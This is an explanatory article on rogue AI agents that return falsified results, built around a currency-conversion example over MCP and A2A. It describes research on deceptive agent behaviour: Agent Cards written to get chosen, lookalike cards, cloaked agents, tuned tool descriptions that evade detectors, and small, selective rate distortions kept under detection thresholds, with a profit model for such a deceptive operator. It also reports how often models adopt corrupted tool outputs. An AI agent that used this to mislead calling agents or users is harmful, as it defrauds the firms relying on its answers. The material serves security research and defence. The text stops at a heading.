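# Falsified results from a rogue AI agent, illustrated by currency conversion

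## How one agent asks another for an exchange rate

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (software that reads and writes text) works through a task step by step and calls other programs. Some agents hand part of a task over a network to another agent, which a different company may run. The *calling agent* talks to the user and hands over the work, and the *remote agent* does the work and replies. A remote agent is a *rogue agent* if it deliberately acts against its caller, either because its operator is malicious or because someone has taken it over. A rogue agent can send back a *falsified result*, a reply that has the expected form and reports success but contains deliberately wrong data.

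Currency conversion illustrates the problem well because the answer is a single number that anyone can look up, and the cost of an error is easy to calculate. Programmers have also published several complete currency agents as teaching examples, so a reader can trace a request through the code line by line.

In this invented example, a British supplier invoices an American firm for 50,000 pounds (GBP), payable in US dollars (USD) at the day's rate. That day 1 GBP = 1.3000 USD, so the firm owes 50,000 × 1.3000 = 65,000 USD. Someone in the accounts department asks the firm's AI assistant for the dollar figure, and the assistant asks a currency agent that another company runs.

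### What counts as the right rate

An exchange rate has a direction. "1 GBP = 1.3000 USD" gives dollars per pound, and the same rate in pounds per dollar is "1 USD = 0.7692 GBP". A program that converts 50,000 pounds to dollars by multiplying by 0.7692 gets 38,460 instead of 65,000, because it applied a correct rate in the wrong direction.

A currency also has two prices at any moment. A dealer might buy pounds at 1.2998 dollars and sell them at 1.3002. The gap between the two is the *spread*, and the midpoint, here 1.3000, is the *mid-market rate*. Small customers rarely get the midpoint. A high-street bank adds a margin and might charge the firm 1.3300 dollars per pound in the same minute, so an agent asked what a pound costs at that bank could honestly answer 1.3300.

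A *reference rate* is a rate that a known body publishes at a stated time for comparison. The European Central Bank, for example, publishes a set each working day. In the invoice example, the mid-market rate and the reference rate are both 1.3000, so it doesn't matter which one "the day's rate" means, though it might in a real contract.

Two honest sources will therefore often disagree in the last digits. They may have taken their readings hours apart or asked different dealers, and on a Sunday one of them may still be showing Friday's rate. If a second source gives 1.3007, the invoice comes to 65,035 USD, and the 35-dollar difference is not due to fraud. Any test for a false rate has to allow for such differences.

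### Tool calls, MCP and A2A

A language model on its own has no access to today's exchange rate, because its training text is months or years old. The *harness*, the ordinary program code around the model, provides access through tool calls. It adds a list of tools to the text that the model reads, giving each tool's name, description and arguments. To use a tool, the model writes a call, such as `get_exchange_rate` with GBP and USD as arguments. The harness runs the call and adds whatever comes back, the *tool return*, to the text that the model reads before it continues writing.

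The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting an agent to its tools. A program that offers tools is called an MCP server. The agent's side requests a list of the server's tools and then sends it calls. According to the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a result can carry free text, structured data (values under named fields, in a format called JSON) or both, and a flag that marks errors. The server may also publish an output schema that defines the fields and their types. If it does, the server must follow the schema, and the agent's side should check that it has. A schema for exchange rates could require the field `rate` to hold a number, but it would accept 13 as well as 1.3 unless its author had also set limits.

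MCP versions are named after their release dates, and the current one is 2026-07-28. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts it as the fifth release. This version's main change was to drop sessions, so each request now carries everything the server needs to answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to its roadmap, the project aims to publish the next release on 30 March 2027.

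The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an open standard that lets agents from different vendors find each other, delegate tasks and exchange results over HTTP, the protocol used for ordinary web traffic. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The current version, 1.0, dates from 12 March 2026, according to the programmers' guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, as announced in *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026).

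Many companies endorse A2A, but it is less clear how many use it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations and some production use. Rijo reports that 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

A2A standardises four things:

- An *Agent Card* is a file in which a remote agent's operator gives its name, its address, its skills and the way to log in. The operator publishes it at a fixed place on its own site.
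- A *message* carries a question or an answer. Its parts can be text, raw bytes, a link or structured data.
- A *task* is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state such as "working", "completed" or "failed".
- An *artifact* is what the task produced, in this case the converted amount.

The operator writes the Agent Card, which describes its agent. Ghumare notes that a calling agent reads the listed skills when it decides where to send work, and likens the examples in them to product copy. Anyone who wants to attract requests therefore has a reason to target the card. Version 1.0 lets operators sign their cards, which helps establish whose card it is.

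### One request, there and back

The fullest public sample is Google's *Getting Started with MCP, ADK and A2A*, a tutorial in which a travel assistant passes currency questions to a separate currency agent. With the firm's accounts assistant in place of the travel assistant, the request goes like this:

1. The user asks what 50,000 GBP comes to in dollars.
2. The calling agent's model has a standing instruction to delegate currency questions, so it writes a call to the currency agent. In Google's code the remote agent sits in the list of tools, and the model calls it exactly as it would call a calculator.
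3. The calling agent's harness sends the question as an A2A message, in plain words, to the currency agent's address.
4. The currency agent's server opens a task and hands the words to its own model.
5. That model calls `get_exchange_rate` and fills in three arguments: the currency to convert from, the currency to convert to, and a date, which is "latest" unless the model chooses another.
6. An MCP server runs the tool, which sends a web request to Frankfurter, a free public service that republishes central banks' reference rates.

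The sample's calling agent has the currency agent's address in its settings and doesn't look for other currency agents. Accenture's *Integrate A2A-exposed agents using the A2AClientAgent* similarly connects the company's own platform to another public currency agent. The developer writes a one-line description that assigns all currency queries to that agent, and the platform forwards them.

Frankfurter returns a small piece of structured data. The tool checks that the web request succeeded and that the data contain a field called `rates`, then passes all the data to the currency agent's model. The model writes a sentence, and the agent's code wraps it in an artifact, marks the task as completed, and sends the artifact and the task status to the calling agent. The calling agent's model reads the sentence and writes an answer for the user.

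A task marked "completed" may not contain an exchange rate. In the similar sample in Google Cloud's *Develop an Agent2Agent agent*, the code marks a task as completed whenever the model has produced any text. That agent's instructions tell the model to inform the user if the rate lookup fails, so even an apology would reach the caller as a completed task.

### What the reply leaves out

For the invoice, Frankfurter's answer to the tool would look like this, with an invented date:

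```json
{"amount": 1.0, "base": "GBP", "date": "2026-10-06", "rates": {"USD": 1.3}}
```

`base` names the currency of which there is one unit, so the direction of the rate is clear. The data include a date but not the hour, the publisher, or whether 1.3 is a midpoint, a selling price or a reference rate. A programmer who knows Frankfurter can find some of this in its documentation. The "latest" rate may not be today's. In a server log from 4 June 2025 that Google reproduces, a request for the "latest" rate returned the rate for 3 June, which is normal for a service that updates once each working day.

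The calling agent never receives this piece of data. It receives something like:

> 50,000 GBP is about 65,000 USD at the current rate of 1 GBP = 1.3000 USD.

The word "current" has replaced the date. The sample replies in the tutorials also give no date for the rate. The reply to Google's own test question, about 100 dollars in pounds, contains an amount and a rate to five decimal places, but no date or source. The blog post *Building A2A Agents with LangGraph and watsonx.ai*, from November 2025, prints a complete reply from another currency agent, which gives 1 USD as equivalent to 0.9 EUR. If that rate was rounded to one decimal place, the original could have been anything from 0.85 to 0.95, a margin of more than 5% either way, and the reader cannot tell whether the tool or the model rounded it. The reply does include a time, down to the microsecond, but this is when the task finished,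 and the rate itself could be a day or a year old.

A2A does not force this loss on anyone. A message or an artifact can carry structured data, and a currency agent could forward Frankfurter's fields untouched and add the publisher's name. The samples' authors chose plain text. (Older samples also look different on the page, because version 1.0 renamed many fields and states. The Agentic AI Foundation lists the changes, among them "completed", which became `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`.)

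### Where the number can change

The rate passes through several programs, at least two language models and a number of network links, and it can change at any of them. How a model words the question can also affect the result, before any number exists.

| Place | What happens there | How the final figure can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calling agent's model, asking | Words the question | Wrong currency pair or wrong date |
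| Remote agent's model, asking | Fills in the tool's arguments | Swaps the currencies, or skips the tool and answers from memory |
| Rate service | Supplies the rate | Publishes a mistaken or outdated figure |
| Tool server | Fetches the data and passes them on | A bug, or a line of code that someone put there on purpose, alters the rate |
| Remote agent's model, answering | Turns data into a sentence | Rounds, inverts or miscalculates, or follows an instruction to shade the rate |
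| Remote agent's code | Puts the sentence into an artifact | Replaces the number before sending |
| Network links | Carry each request and reply | Someone with access to the link rewrites the traffic |
| Calling agent's model, answering | Reports to the user | Miscopies the rate or multiplies wrongly |

The remote agent's operator controls its model, its code and its choice of rate service. In Google's sample, the operator also controls the tool server. The calling agent sees none of this, by design. An early version of the A2A specification, which the A2A Protocol project published in 2025, lists "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles, under which agents work together based on what they declare and exchange, without having to share their plans or how their tools work. According to Ghumare, the caller gets a card, a task identifier and the task's states, but not the remote agent's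 tools, memory, model or plan.

This design lets a company offer an agent without revealing how it works, and lets two agents cooperate even if their makers used entirely different software. But the log entry that shows what Frankfurter really returned stays on the remote operator's machines. The complete reply in *Building A2A Agents with LangGraph and watsonx.ai* has a task history that includes progress messages about looking up and processing the exchange rates. These messages don't prove that a lookup took place, because they are only text sent by the remote agent, and an agent that had contacted no rate service could send the same text.

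So if the firm's assistant receives a wrong rate, there are three quite different stories that could lie behind it.

The remote agent may be honest but have a faulty source. If Frankfurter, or whatever service the operator uses, publishes a wrong rate, the agent passes it on. Everyone who asks about that currency pair then tends to get the same error, which also appears in the operator's log. An honest agent's model may also miswrite the rate in its reply. Those errors will be more scattered, and the log will show the correct rate.

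A third party controlling the link between the two agents may have altered the traffic, so that the remote agent sent 1.3000 but the calling agent received a different value. Comparing the two agents' records would immediately reveal this. If the third party instead altered the traffic between the tool and the rate service, the agents' records would match, but both would contain the wrong rate.

Or the remote agent may be dishonest. Its tool fetched 1.3000 correctly and nobody altered the traffic, but the agent sent a different number because its operator, or an intruder in its systems, wanted it to. Whoever controls the agent also keeps the log, and can choose which customers to cheat, on which days and by how much, while answering everyone else truthfully. The accounts assistant receives one well-formed sentence in a completed task, just as it would in the other two cases.

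## How a rogue agent gets the request and falsifies the rate

A rogue currency agent can't affect the invoice until the accounts assistant sends it a question. In the Google and Accenture samples, a developer decides in advance which agent receives currency questions, so an attacker would have to mislead the developer or take over the chosen agent. Other calling agents use a model to choose from several Agent Cards, so an attacker who writes one of those cards can influence the choice directly.

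### Getting chosen

Less than two weeks after Google announced A2A, the security consultant Neaves (2025) tried this with a currency question in *Agent In the Middle*. He set up four dummy agents on his own computer. One repeated the user's words, one gave the weather, one converted currencies, and the fourth was called RogueAgent. He wrote in RogueAgent's card that it was good at everything and should receive every task. The calling model had instructions to read the cards and pick the most suitable agent.

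Neaves asked what 1 GBP was in USD, and the model picked RogueAgent. The reasoning he reproduces goes back and forth. At one point the model names the currency converter as the most appropriate agent, then prefers RogueAgent because that agent would cover more.

The security firm Trustwave published the post on 21 April 2025 and credited it to its SpiderLabs team. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* is a later copy. The post reports a single trial and doesn't name the model. Neaves didn't try a card that included the boast but not the request to be chosen, so the trial doesn't separate their effects. He had written the agents' replies in advance, and no agent looked up a rate. He suggested two false answers, 100 dollars to the pound or a rate shifted too slightly to cause alarm, but didn't test either.

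He was mainly interested in the users' data. An intruder who has broken into one agent normally sees only that agent's tasks, but exaggerating the agent's card also attracts tasks that would otherwise go to other agents. In the invoice example, the intruder would learn from the question alone that the firm is about to pay 50,000 pounds.

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran many more trials. They built a system from the A2A project's official samples, with one calling agent and three remote agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave it tasks in travel, healthcare and finance and tried six attacks on it.

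In one attack, the attacker publishes lookalikes of a genuine Agent Card, each with a small alteration, such as a letter replaced by a near-identical one from another alphabet. The model has to pick out the genuine card. Several models from 2024 and 2025 failed to do so about 82% of the time on average.

This figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because each test had one genuine card and ten lookalikes, so a model choosing at random would have failed about 91% of the time. With only three lookalikes, the models failed 76% of the time, and random choice would have failed 75%. The models could hardly tell the cards apart, but they didn't favor the false ones as Neaves's model favored RogueAgent. The test recipe also lists nine alterations, only one of which changes the web address where the request would go. Picking a card with any of the other eight counts as a successful attack, even though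 the request would still go to the genuine agent's address.

In another of the attacks, *capability cloaking*, an agent with a harmless card does something else once it receives work, which is closer to falsifying a rate. Li and colleagues placed one such agent among honest ones and counted the attack as successful if the system did not detect it, which was the case in every trial. Scores on ordinary tasks fell from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance and from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare.

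The remaining four attacks trap agents in endless loops, fill them with unfinished tasks, make them fetch private files, or put a harmful script into a reply. None of the six consists only of a false value in an otherwise normal reply. The cloaked agent did return false numbers, but its instructions, printed in the appendix, were to invent everything, inflate all figures by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and add a banner declaring the data fabricated. It is worrying that the system failed to react to data openly labelled as fabricated, but the trials didn't include a believable rate that was 0.5% too high. The task scores also don't show how often a false number reached a user.

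### Subtler descriptions and false labels

Neaves's card contained an explicit request to be chosen, and software can search for such requests. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, showed that an attacker doesn't need one. They had one language model repeatedly rewrite a malicious tool's description until it read naturally and a second model, choosing among several tools, picked the malicious one. They studied tools rather than A2A agents, but the difference is small in a system like Google's sample, where the remote agent is in the calling model's list of tools.

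These descriptions also worked on models not used in the tuning. Given lists of ten tools, GPT-5 picked the malicious tool over the honest one in up to 92.13% of cases. On the model used for tuning, lengthening the list from ten tools to twenty lowered the success rate from 88.65% to 80.14%.

The five detectors Dai and colleagues tried flagged at most 4.25% of the tuned descriptions. Three of the same detectors flagged every description from an older method that marks its instructions with a conspicuous tag. Human readers ranked six descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least), and gave the tuned ones an average rank of 4.00 and the honest ones 4.03. So a person who reviews a currency agent's description before approving it may not notice that it was tuned.

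The name an agent appears under can also influence the choice. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave calling agents 1,890 computer tasks with four helper agents, one of which had a risky goal. When they swapped the labels showing whether a helper belonged to the calling agent's own model family, the calling agent obtained the risky answer nearly three times as often. Even when another helper contradicted that answer, the calling agent acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average. The tasks involved files and software, so these figures may not carry over to exchange rates.

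Such attacks still seem rare among public A2A agents. For *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 valid Agent Cards. Two reviewers judged 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency analysis service. Its operator used the same trick as RogueAgent, with politer wording, by slipping a sentence into the marketing text that asked for the service to be the top recommendation.

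The reviewers judged only the text of the cards, so an agent that returns a false exchange rate would count as benign if its card were modest and accurate. The survey also couldn't cover cards on companies' private networks. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues then had language models screen the same 310 cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 doubtful ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged nearly half of the benign ones, which would make it hard to use for screening agents.

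### When an approved agent turns bad

An attacker doesn't need any of this if the firm already uses the agent. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes a *rug pull*, possible in both MCP and A2A, in which an agent or tool behaves well until others depend on it and then changes. The operator may have planned this from the start, or an intruder may have taken over an honest operator's systems. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider a takeover more severe because the intruder inherits the trust the firm has already granted, including a place on its list of approved agents.

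*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the software on the user's side gives no alert when a tool's definition changes. It also lists gradual drift, in which each change is too small to raise an alarm. A remote currency agent is even harder to monitor because its definition needn't change at all. The operator can edit one line of code on its own server while the agent's name, address and listed skills stay the same, and a review done before the edit wouldn't detect it.

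In the closest experiment, Yan, Mei and colleagues (*TradeTrap*, 2025) placed a fake MCP server between a stock-trading agent and its data sources. The server worked normally until a set date, then replaced the real prices and news with invented ones. In a replay of one October's trading, the agent bought heavily during an invented crash on the 22nd and sold everything during an invented recovery on the 23rd. Although the server was fake from the start, the agent couldn't have distinguished it from an honest one that later changed. But the false prices moved dramatically, so the result may not apply to a steady error of 0.5%.

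### False data and hidden instructions

Once the question arrives, a rogue agent could hide instructions to the calling agent in its reply. This is prompt injection, and RogueAgent's card was an example of it at an earlier stage. But a falsified rate is just a number, which is what the calling agent asked for, so a filter that looks for commands in the reply would not detect it.

Injected instructions and fabricated information can also differ in how well they work. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) compares them across roughly 10,000 decisions by trading agents to buy, sell or hold one of 15 stocks. Injected instructions succeeded 14% of the time and fabricated information 62%. The paper's explanation is that a strict trading policy resists attempts to change its rules, but the agent's job requires it to act on information. Fake news about a company isn't the same as a false exchange rate,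 but the accounts assistant is in a similar position. It could reasonably ignore an order from a currency agent, but it needs the rate to answer the user.

Security researchers have paid less attention to false answers than to theft and damage. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 kinds of malicious behaviour by tools, though it doesn't claim the list is complete. Its category for damage to data and code includes poisoned memory, deleted files and downloaded programs, but not tools that give their caller a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues also note that source-code scanners can't be used on a tool available only over a network, which is how the firm's assistant reaches the currency agent.

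### Forms of falsification

The table shows what different false replies would do to the 50,000-pound invoice. The stale rate is invented for the example.

| Form | What the rogue agent reports | Dollar figure | Difference from 65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross error | 1 GBP = 100 USD | 5,000,000 | +4,935,000 |
| Small distortion | 1 GBP = 1.3065 USD | 65,325 | +325 |
| Inverted direction | 1 GBP = 0.7692 USD | 38,460 | −26,540 |
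| Stale rate | 1 GBP = 1.3130 USD, the rate from a week ago | 65,650 | +650 |
| Wrong multiplication | 1 GBP = 1.3000 USD, but a false total | 65,325 | +325 |
| Selective lying | The true rate to most callers, 1.3065 to some | 65,000 or 65,325 | 0 or +325 |

The gross error is Neaves's own example. Anyone who has changed pounds into dollars would see that it is absurd, but a program that simply passes the figure on might not detect the error.

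A small distortion is much harder to recognise, because few people know the day's rate to four decimal places. The rogue agent's 1.3065 is still further from the true rate than honest sources usually are from each other. The second source in the earlier example gave 1.3007, which added 35 dollars to the invoice, and the rogue agent adds more than nine times as much. But the distortion of 0.5% is well below the margin at the high-street bank, which charged 1.3300. If someone questioned the rate, the operator could say that it includes a fee, and nothing in the reply would contradict this.

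Inverting the rate can also be passed off as an accident, since honest programmers make the same mistake. If the true rate is r, the inverted rate is 1/r, and the relative error is 1/r² − 1. At 1.3000, the error is about −41%, which is hard to overlook on an invoice. For two currencies trading at 1.0025, it would be only about −0.5%, as small and innocent-looking as the distortion in the main example.

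A stale rate is a real rate given with a false date or no date. The operator could keep the last five days' reference rates and always quote the highest. Anyone who looked up the figure would find that a central bank had published it, though on another day. The sample replies described earlier omit the date, so a caller who receives one can't point to a false statement. An operator can also mislabel the kind of rate. If it passes off the high-street bank's 1.3300 as the mid-market rate, the invoice rises to 66,500 dollars.

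In a wrong multiplication, the rogue agent reports the correct rate but a wrong total. For example, it might convert 50,000 GBP to 65,325 USD at a rate of 1.3000, when the correct total is 65,000 USD. Comparing the rate with an outside source would not reveal the error, but multiplying the amount by the rate would, and that takes one line of code. The error does harm only if the calling agent uses the total without checking it.

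Selective lying can be combined with any of the other forms. The operator may recognise a customer by its login, and it often knows the amount because the calling agent passes on the user's full question, even though a rate lookup doesn't need the amount. If the request contains only the currencies, the rogue agent can't base its lies on the amount, but it can still base them on the customer.

This form is also hard to detect with an ordinary test, because someone trying out a currency agent will probably ask about a small round number. Neaves asked about 1 pound, and Google's test question was about 100 dollars. An operator who falsifies only amounts above 10,000 pounds would answer both questions correctly, however often the tester repeated them.

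All of these are easy to produce. The operator could instruct its model to skew the rate slightly, but a model may refuse, miscalculate or do it inconsistently. Ordinary code that changes the number after the model has finished is more reliable. For the small, selective distortion, the code would only have to multiply the number by 1.005 when the amount meets a condition.

### What the error costs

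The loss follows from three numbers. Let A be the amount in pounds, r the true rate in dollars per pound, and r′ the reported rate. The relative error is

e = (r′ − r) / r

The firm should pay A × r dollars and actually pays A × r′. The difference is

loss = A × r′ − A × r = A × (r′ − r) = A × r × e

So the loss is the amount, times the true rate, times the relative error. For the invoice:

e = (1.3065 − 1.3000) / 1.3000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

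loss = 50,000 × 1.3000 × 0.005 = 325 USD

The firm pays 65,325 dollars instead of 65,000. If the reported rate is too low, e is negative and the firm pays too little, as it would with the inverted rate. If the agent reports the true rate but multiplies wrongly, r′ has to be calculated from the total. Dividing 65,325 by 50,000 gives 1.3065, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

Losing 325 dollars on one invoice is only a nuisance to a sizable firm. But if the firm pays 2,000 such invoices in a year and the rogue agent adds 0.5% to each, the firm pays 130,650,000 dollars instead of the 130,000,000 it owes, a loss of 650,000. With a constant error, the loss is 0.5% of the total owed, regardless of the number of invoices.

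This also shows why an operator gives up little money by lying selectively. Suppose instead that 1,900 of the 2,000 invoices are for 200 pounds and only 100 are for 50,000 pounds. A 0.5% error brings in 1.30 dollars on each small invoice, or 2,470 dollars in all, and 325 dollars on each large one, or 32,500 dollars in all. An operator who lies only about the large invoices gives a true answer 95% of the time and still collects about 93% of what it could have taken by lying every time. Someone checking replies at random would need to check 20, on average, to find one false rate.

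### Who gains

When the firm pays 65,325 dollars, the extra 325 goes to the supplier. A rogue operator that only quotes rates gains nothing from this unless it has an arrangement with the supplier or is secretly the same business. A supplier who isn't involved may notice the overpayment and return it, in which case the firm loses little more than time.

The company that runs the currency agent can profit directly if it also exchanges the money. Suppose the firm needs 50,000 pounds to pay its supplier and buys them from that company. The company buys the pounds for 65,000 dollars, charges the firm 65,325 and keeps the difference. The firm may never find out, because the supplier receives exactly 50,000 pounds and has no reason to complain.

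Whether the operator quotes too high or too low a rate depends on whether the firm is buying or selling pounds. If the firm had 50,000 pounds to sell, the operator would quote too low a rate, such as 1.2935, pay out 64,675 dollars for pounds worth 65,000, and again keep 325 dollars. The operator therefore needs to know which the firm is doing, and a question that mentions paying a British supplier shows that it is buying.

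An attacker, such as a rival or an intruder with a grudge, may also want to harm the firm without taking any money. Neaves mentions that an attacker might falsify a result because a later business process uses it as input, which may help the attacker reach another goal. An underpayment could do this as well as an overpayment. If the firm sends 38,460 dollars when it owes 65,000, the supplier will ask for the missing 26,540 and may stop deliveries until it arrives.

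A saboteur can also use errors that would be useless to a thief. If the rogue agent adds 0.5% to one invoice and subtracts 0.5% from the next, the errors cancel out. The total over 2,000 equal invoices is still exactly the correct 130,000,000 dollars, so a check of the yearly total would show nothing wrong. But every supplier has received the wrong amount, and someone will have to correct 2,000 payments.

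### Why a small error can earn more

A thief has to weigh the profit from each lie against the chance of getting caught. A 10% error on the invoice brings in 6,500 dollars, 20 times as much as a 0.5% error. The firm is also much more likely to notice the larger error, and once it does, it will stop using the agent.

A simple model makes the comparison clearer. Let g be the gain from one false rate and p the chance that the firm catches it. Assume that this chance is the same each time, that the operator keeps what it has already taken, and that the scheme ends with the first false rate that the firm catches. The operator then gets away with (1 − p) / p false rates on average, if there is no limit on the number of invoices, so its expected gain is

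g × (1 − p) / p

If the firm catches half of all 10% errors, the operator gets away with one on average and earns 6,500 dollars. If the firm catches only one in 1,000 of the 0.5% errors, the operator gets away with about 864 on average, given the limit of 2,000 invoices. At 325 dollars each, it earns about 281,000 dollars, roughly 43 times as much as with the larger error.

The two chances of detection are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. If the firm still caught the small error one time in 1,000, the 10% error would be the better choice only when the firm caught it less often than about one time in 44. An error of 0.001% would be almost impossible to catch but would bring in only 65 cents per invoice, so the most profitable error is probably somewhere between the largest and the smallest.

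This model's weakest assumption is that the chance of detection is constant. A firm that compares each rate with a second source and tolerates differences of up to 1% will catch every 10% error and no 0.5% error, so p is zero for the small error and the operator can collect the full 650,000 dollars. A dishonest operator that can work out the tolerance will keep its errors just below that limit.

The model also assumes that past gains can't be recovered. But a firm that has kept the date and wording of every reply can check them all against published rates once it discovers one false rate, and may be able to reclaim the money. This is a greater risk for a fraud that takes small amounts over a long period than for one that takes large amounts quickly, because hundreds of false replies may be on file by the time anyone notices.

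## Whether the calling agent notices

The accounts assistant now has a well-formed reply that gives 50,000 GBP as 65,325 USD, at 1 GBP = 1.3065 USD. The assistant's model has to write an answer for the user, and it could question the figure before passing it on.

### What a model can compare a rate with

A model can check a tool's result against what it learned in training, the constraints of the task, and the results of further calls.

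Training helps a model catch gross errors. Text from recent years contains many exchange rates for the pound, nearly all of them above 1 dollar and none near 100, so the model can reject both Neaves's 100 dollars and the inverted 0.7692. But the text doesn't contain today's rate, and last month's rates give no reason to prefer 1.3000 to 1.3065, so a stale rate looks as normal as the current one.

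The task requires a positive rate, pounds and dollars as the currencies, and a total equal to the amount times the rate. Checking these constraints would catch a wrong multiplication but not the 0.5% distortion in the rate, because 50,000 × 1.3065 is 65,325, the total reported.

The calling agent could get the true rate by making another call, but only if it has another source for exchange rates, and the agent in Google's sample doesn't.

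No published experiment seems to give an agent a false exchange rate. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a question about the euro's rate in dollars on 1 January 2022, but the experiment varies the names and descriptions of the available tools, not the returned rate. The benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (2026) does corrupt tool outputs, but only with errors that common sense or basic logic can detect, such as a negative price or a Beijing hotel paired with Japanese yen, so a rate of 1.3065 wouldn't qualify.

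The evidence therefore comes from other tasks. *Tools Fail* (2024) gave models a broken calculator that returned wrong answers without reporting a fault. In one example, which *SHIELDA* (2025) repeats, it returned 205 instead of 25. *ClashEval* (2024) put false passages directly into the prompt. According to *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), it measured how often a model gave up a correct answer for a false one, and how this varied with the size of the error and the model's initial confidence.

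### How often models adopt false returns

Yang and colleagues extended this work to agents that decide when to call a tool. They tested 14 models with a web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that does part of the work and reports back) and a code executor (which runs small programs the agent writes). The tools worked normally, but the researchers altered the answer in each result.

They measured the *adoption rate*, which is the share of cases in which a model puts the corrupted content it was given into its final answer. They also measured the *override rate*, which is the same share counted only on questions the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The override rate is the better measure of misplaced trust, because a model that doesn't know the answer has little choice but to rely on the tool.

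| Tool | Task | Altered content | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | The answer given in the search results | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | Summaries of 45 papers and novels | One main claim in each summary | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 300 arithmetic problems | Every number in the output | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

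These are averages over the 14 models, for errors meant to be plausible. For example, when the question was about the German chancellor, the altered search results named Olaf Scholz, who once held the office. The altered summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced attention with convolution.

The arithmetic test is the most useful for exchange rates, because the researchers changed numbers by a known factor. If o is the correct output, the agent received

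o′ = s × o × r or o′ = s × o ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100

Here p is the size of the error in percent, and s is 1 to keep the sign or −1 to reverse it. With p = 10 and the sign kept, 1.3000 would become 1.4300 by multiplication or 1.1818 by division. With p = 0.5, multiplication gives the rogue agent's 1.3065.

The researchers didn't test errors that small. For the plausible errors, they drew p from 1 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, so about half of the values were below 10. The smallest possible error would have turned 1.3000 into 1.3130, twice as far from the true rate as 1.3065.

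In a second set of arithmetic trials, p ranged from 101 to 10,000, making the answers about 2 to 101 times too large or too small. The models still adopted 24.5% of these numbers. They adopted larger errors less often, so it would be surprising if they adopted an error of 0.5% less often than one of 10%, though this is an extrapolation. The two sets are also too coarse to show how adoption changes between 1% and 100%.

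The search trials had an absurd version too, in which the false answer came from an unrelated question, so an agent might read that the German chancellor was "11". Agents adopted these answers 12.6% of the time on average, far less often than they adopted Scholz, though it is odd that they adopted them at all.

### Which errors get through

False numbers were much easier to detect when their sign was reversed. Yang and colleagues' models adopted 14.7% of the plausible-sized errors with a reversed sign and 56.3% of those with the correct sign. Any believable exchange rate is positive, so 56.3% is the relevant figure for currency conversion, and the overall 35.5% probably understates how often a calling agent would adopt a false rate.

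The models also adopted false products more often than false sums (64.4% compared with 20.5% when the false result had the correct sign). Converting an invoice is a multiplication, but 50,000 × 1.3 is far easier than most of the products in the test, which involved numbers such as 417.206 and 83.951. The models could in principle have detected all these errors by doing the calculation themselves. The accounts assistant can't calculate today's exchange rate, so it is less able to detect a false one.

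The dataset labels each search question by how quickly its answer changes. The adoption rate was 59.7% for facts that never change, 66.1% for slow-changing facts and 76.6% for fast-changing ones. Exchange rates change quickly, so they would belong to the last group.

However, the override rate was about 55% in all three groups, so knowing a permanent fact gave little protection. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading altered search results, several named Albert II, a monkey that had flown earlier but had not reached orbit.

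The test most like the currency case is a smaller one that Yang and colleagues ran on reading comprehension. The calling agent had to answer multiple-choice questions about a long text that only the sub-agent could read. The sub-agent returned a report of eight to ten sentences, and the researchers altered the sentence that decided the answer. The seven models tested were right 99.2% of the time with a correct report and chose the false answer 94.7% of the time with an altered one.

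The models had no other source for what the text said. Without a report, they got 40.3% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The accounts assistant similarly gets today's exchange rates only from the currency agent. So 94.7% is a more realistic guide to how often it would adopt a small distortion than 40.1%, the adoption rate for summaries of papers and novels, many of which the models had already seen in training.

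How the false result reached the model also mattered in the arithmetic test. Six models adopted 40.2% of false results when the code executor returned them, but only 1.8% of the same results when the user stated them and 3.8% when the prompt gave them as background. The executor's prompt also told the model to use the tool, which may explain part of the difference. Google's calling agent likewise has a standing instruction to send currency questions to the currency agent. In the search and sub-agent tests, models adopted false content about as often from the user as from the tool, so they aren't generally more likely to accept it from tools than from people.

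Many real tasks use one tool's result as another's input. Yang and colleagues set 54 problems in which the agent had to find a literary fact, look up a value for it in a supplied table, and do a calculation with that value. Six models solved more than 98% of them when the returned results were correct. When the researchers falsified both the fact and the calculation, accuracy fell to 26.2% with a sub-agent and 19.8% with a web search.

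They didn't report trials in which only one of the two was falsified. An invoice with a false rate would be such a case, and a correct calculation would still give the wrong number of dollars.

### Stronger models

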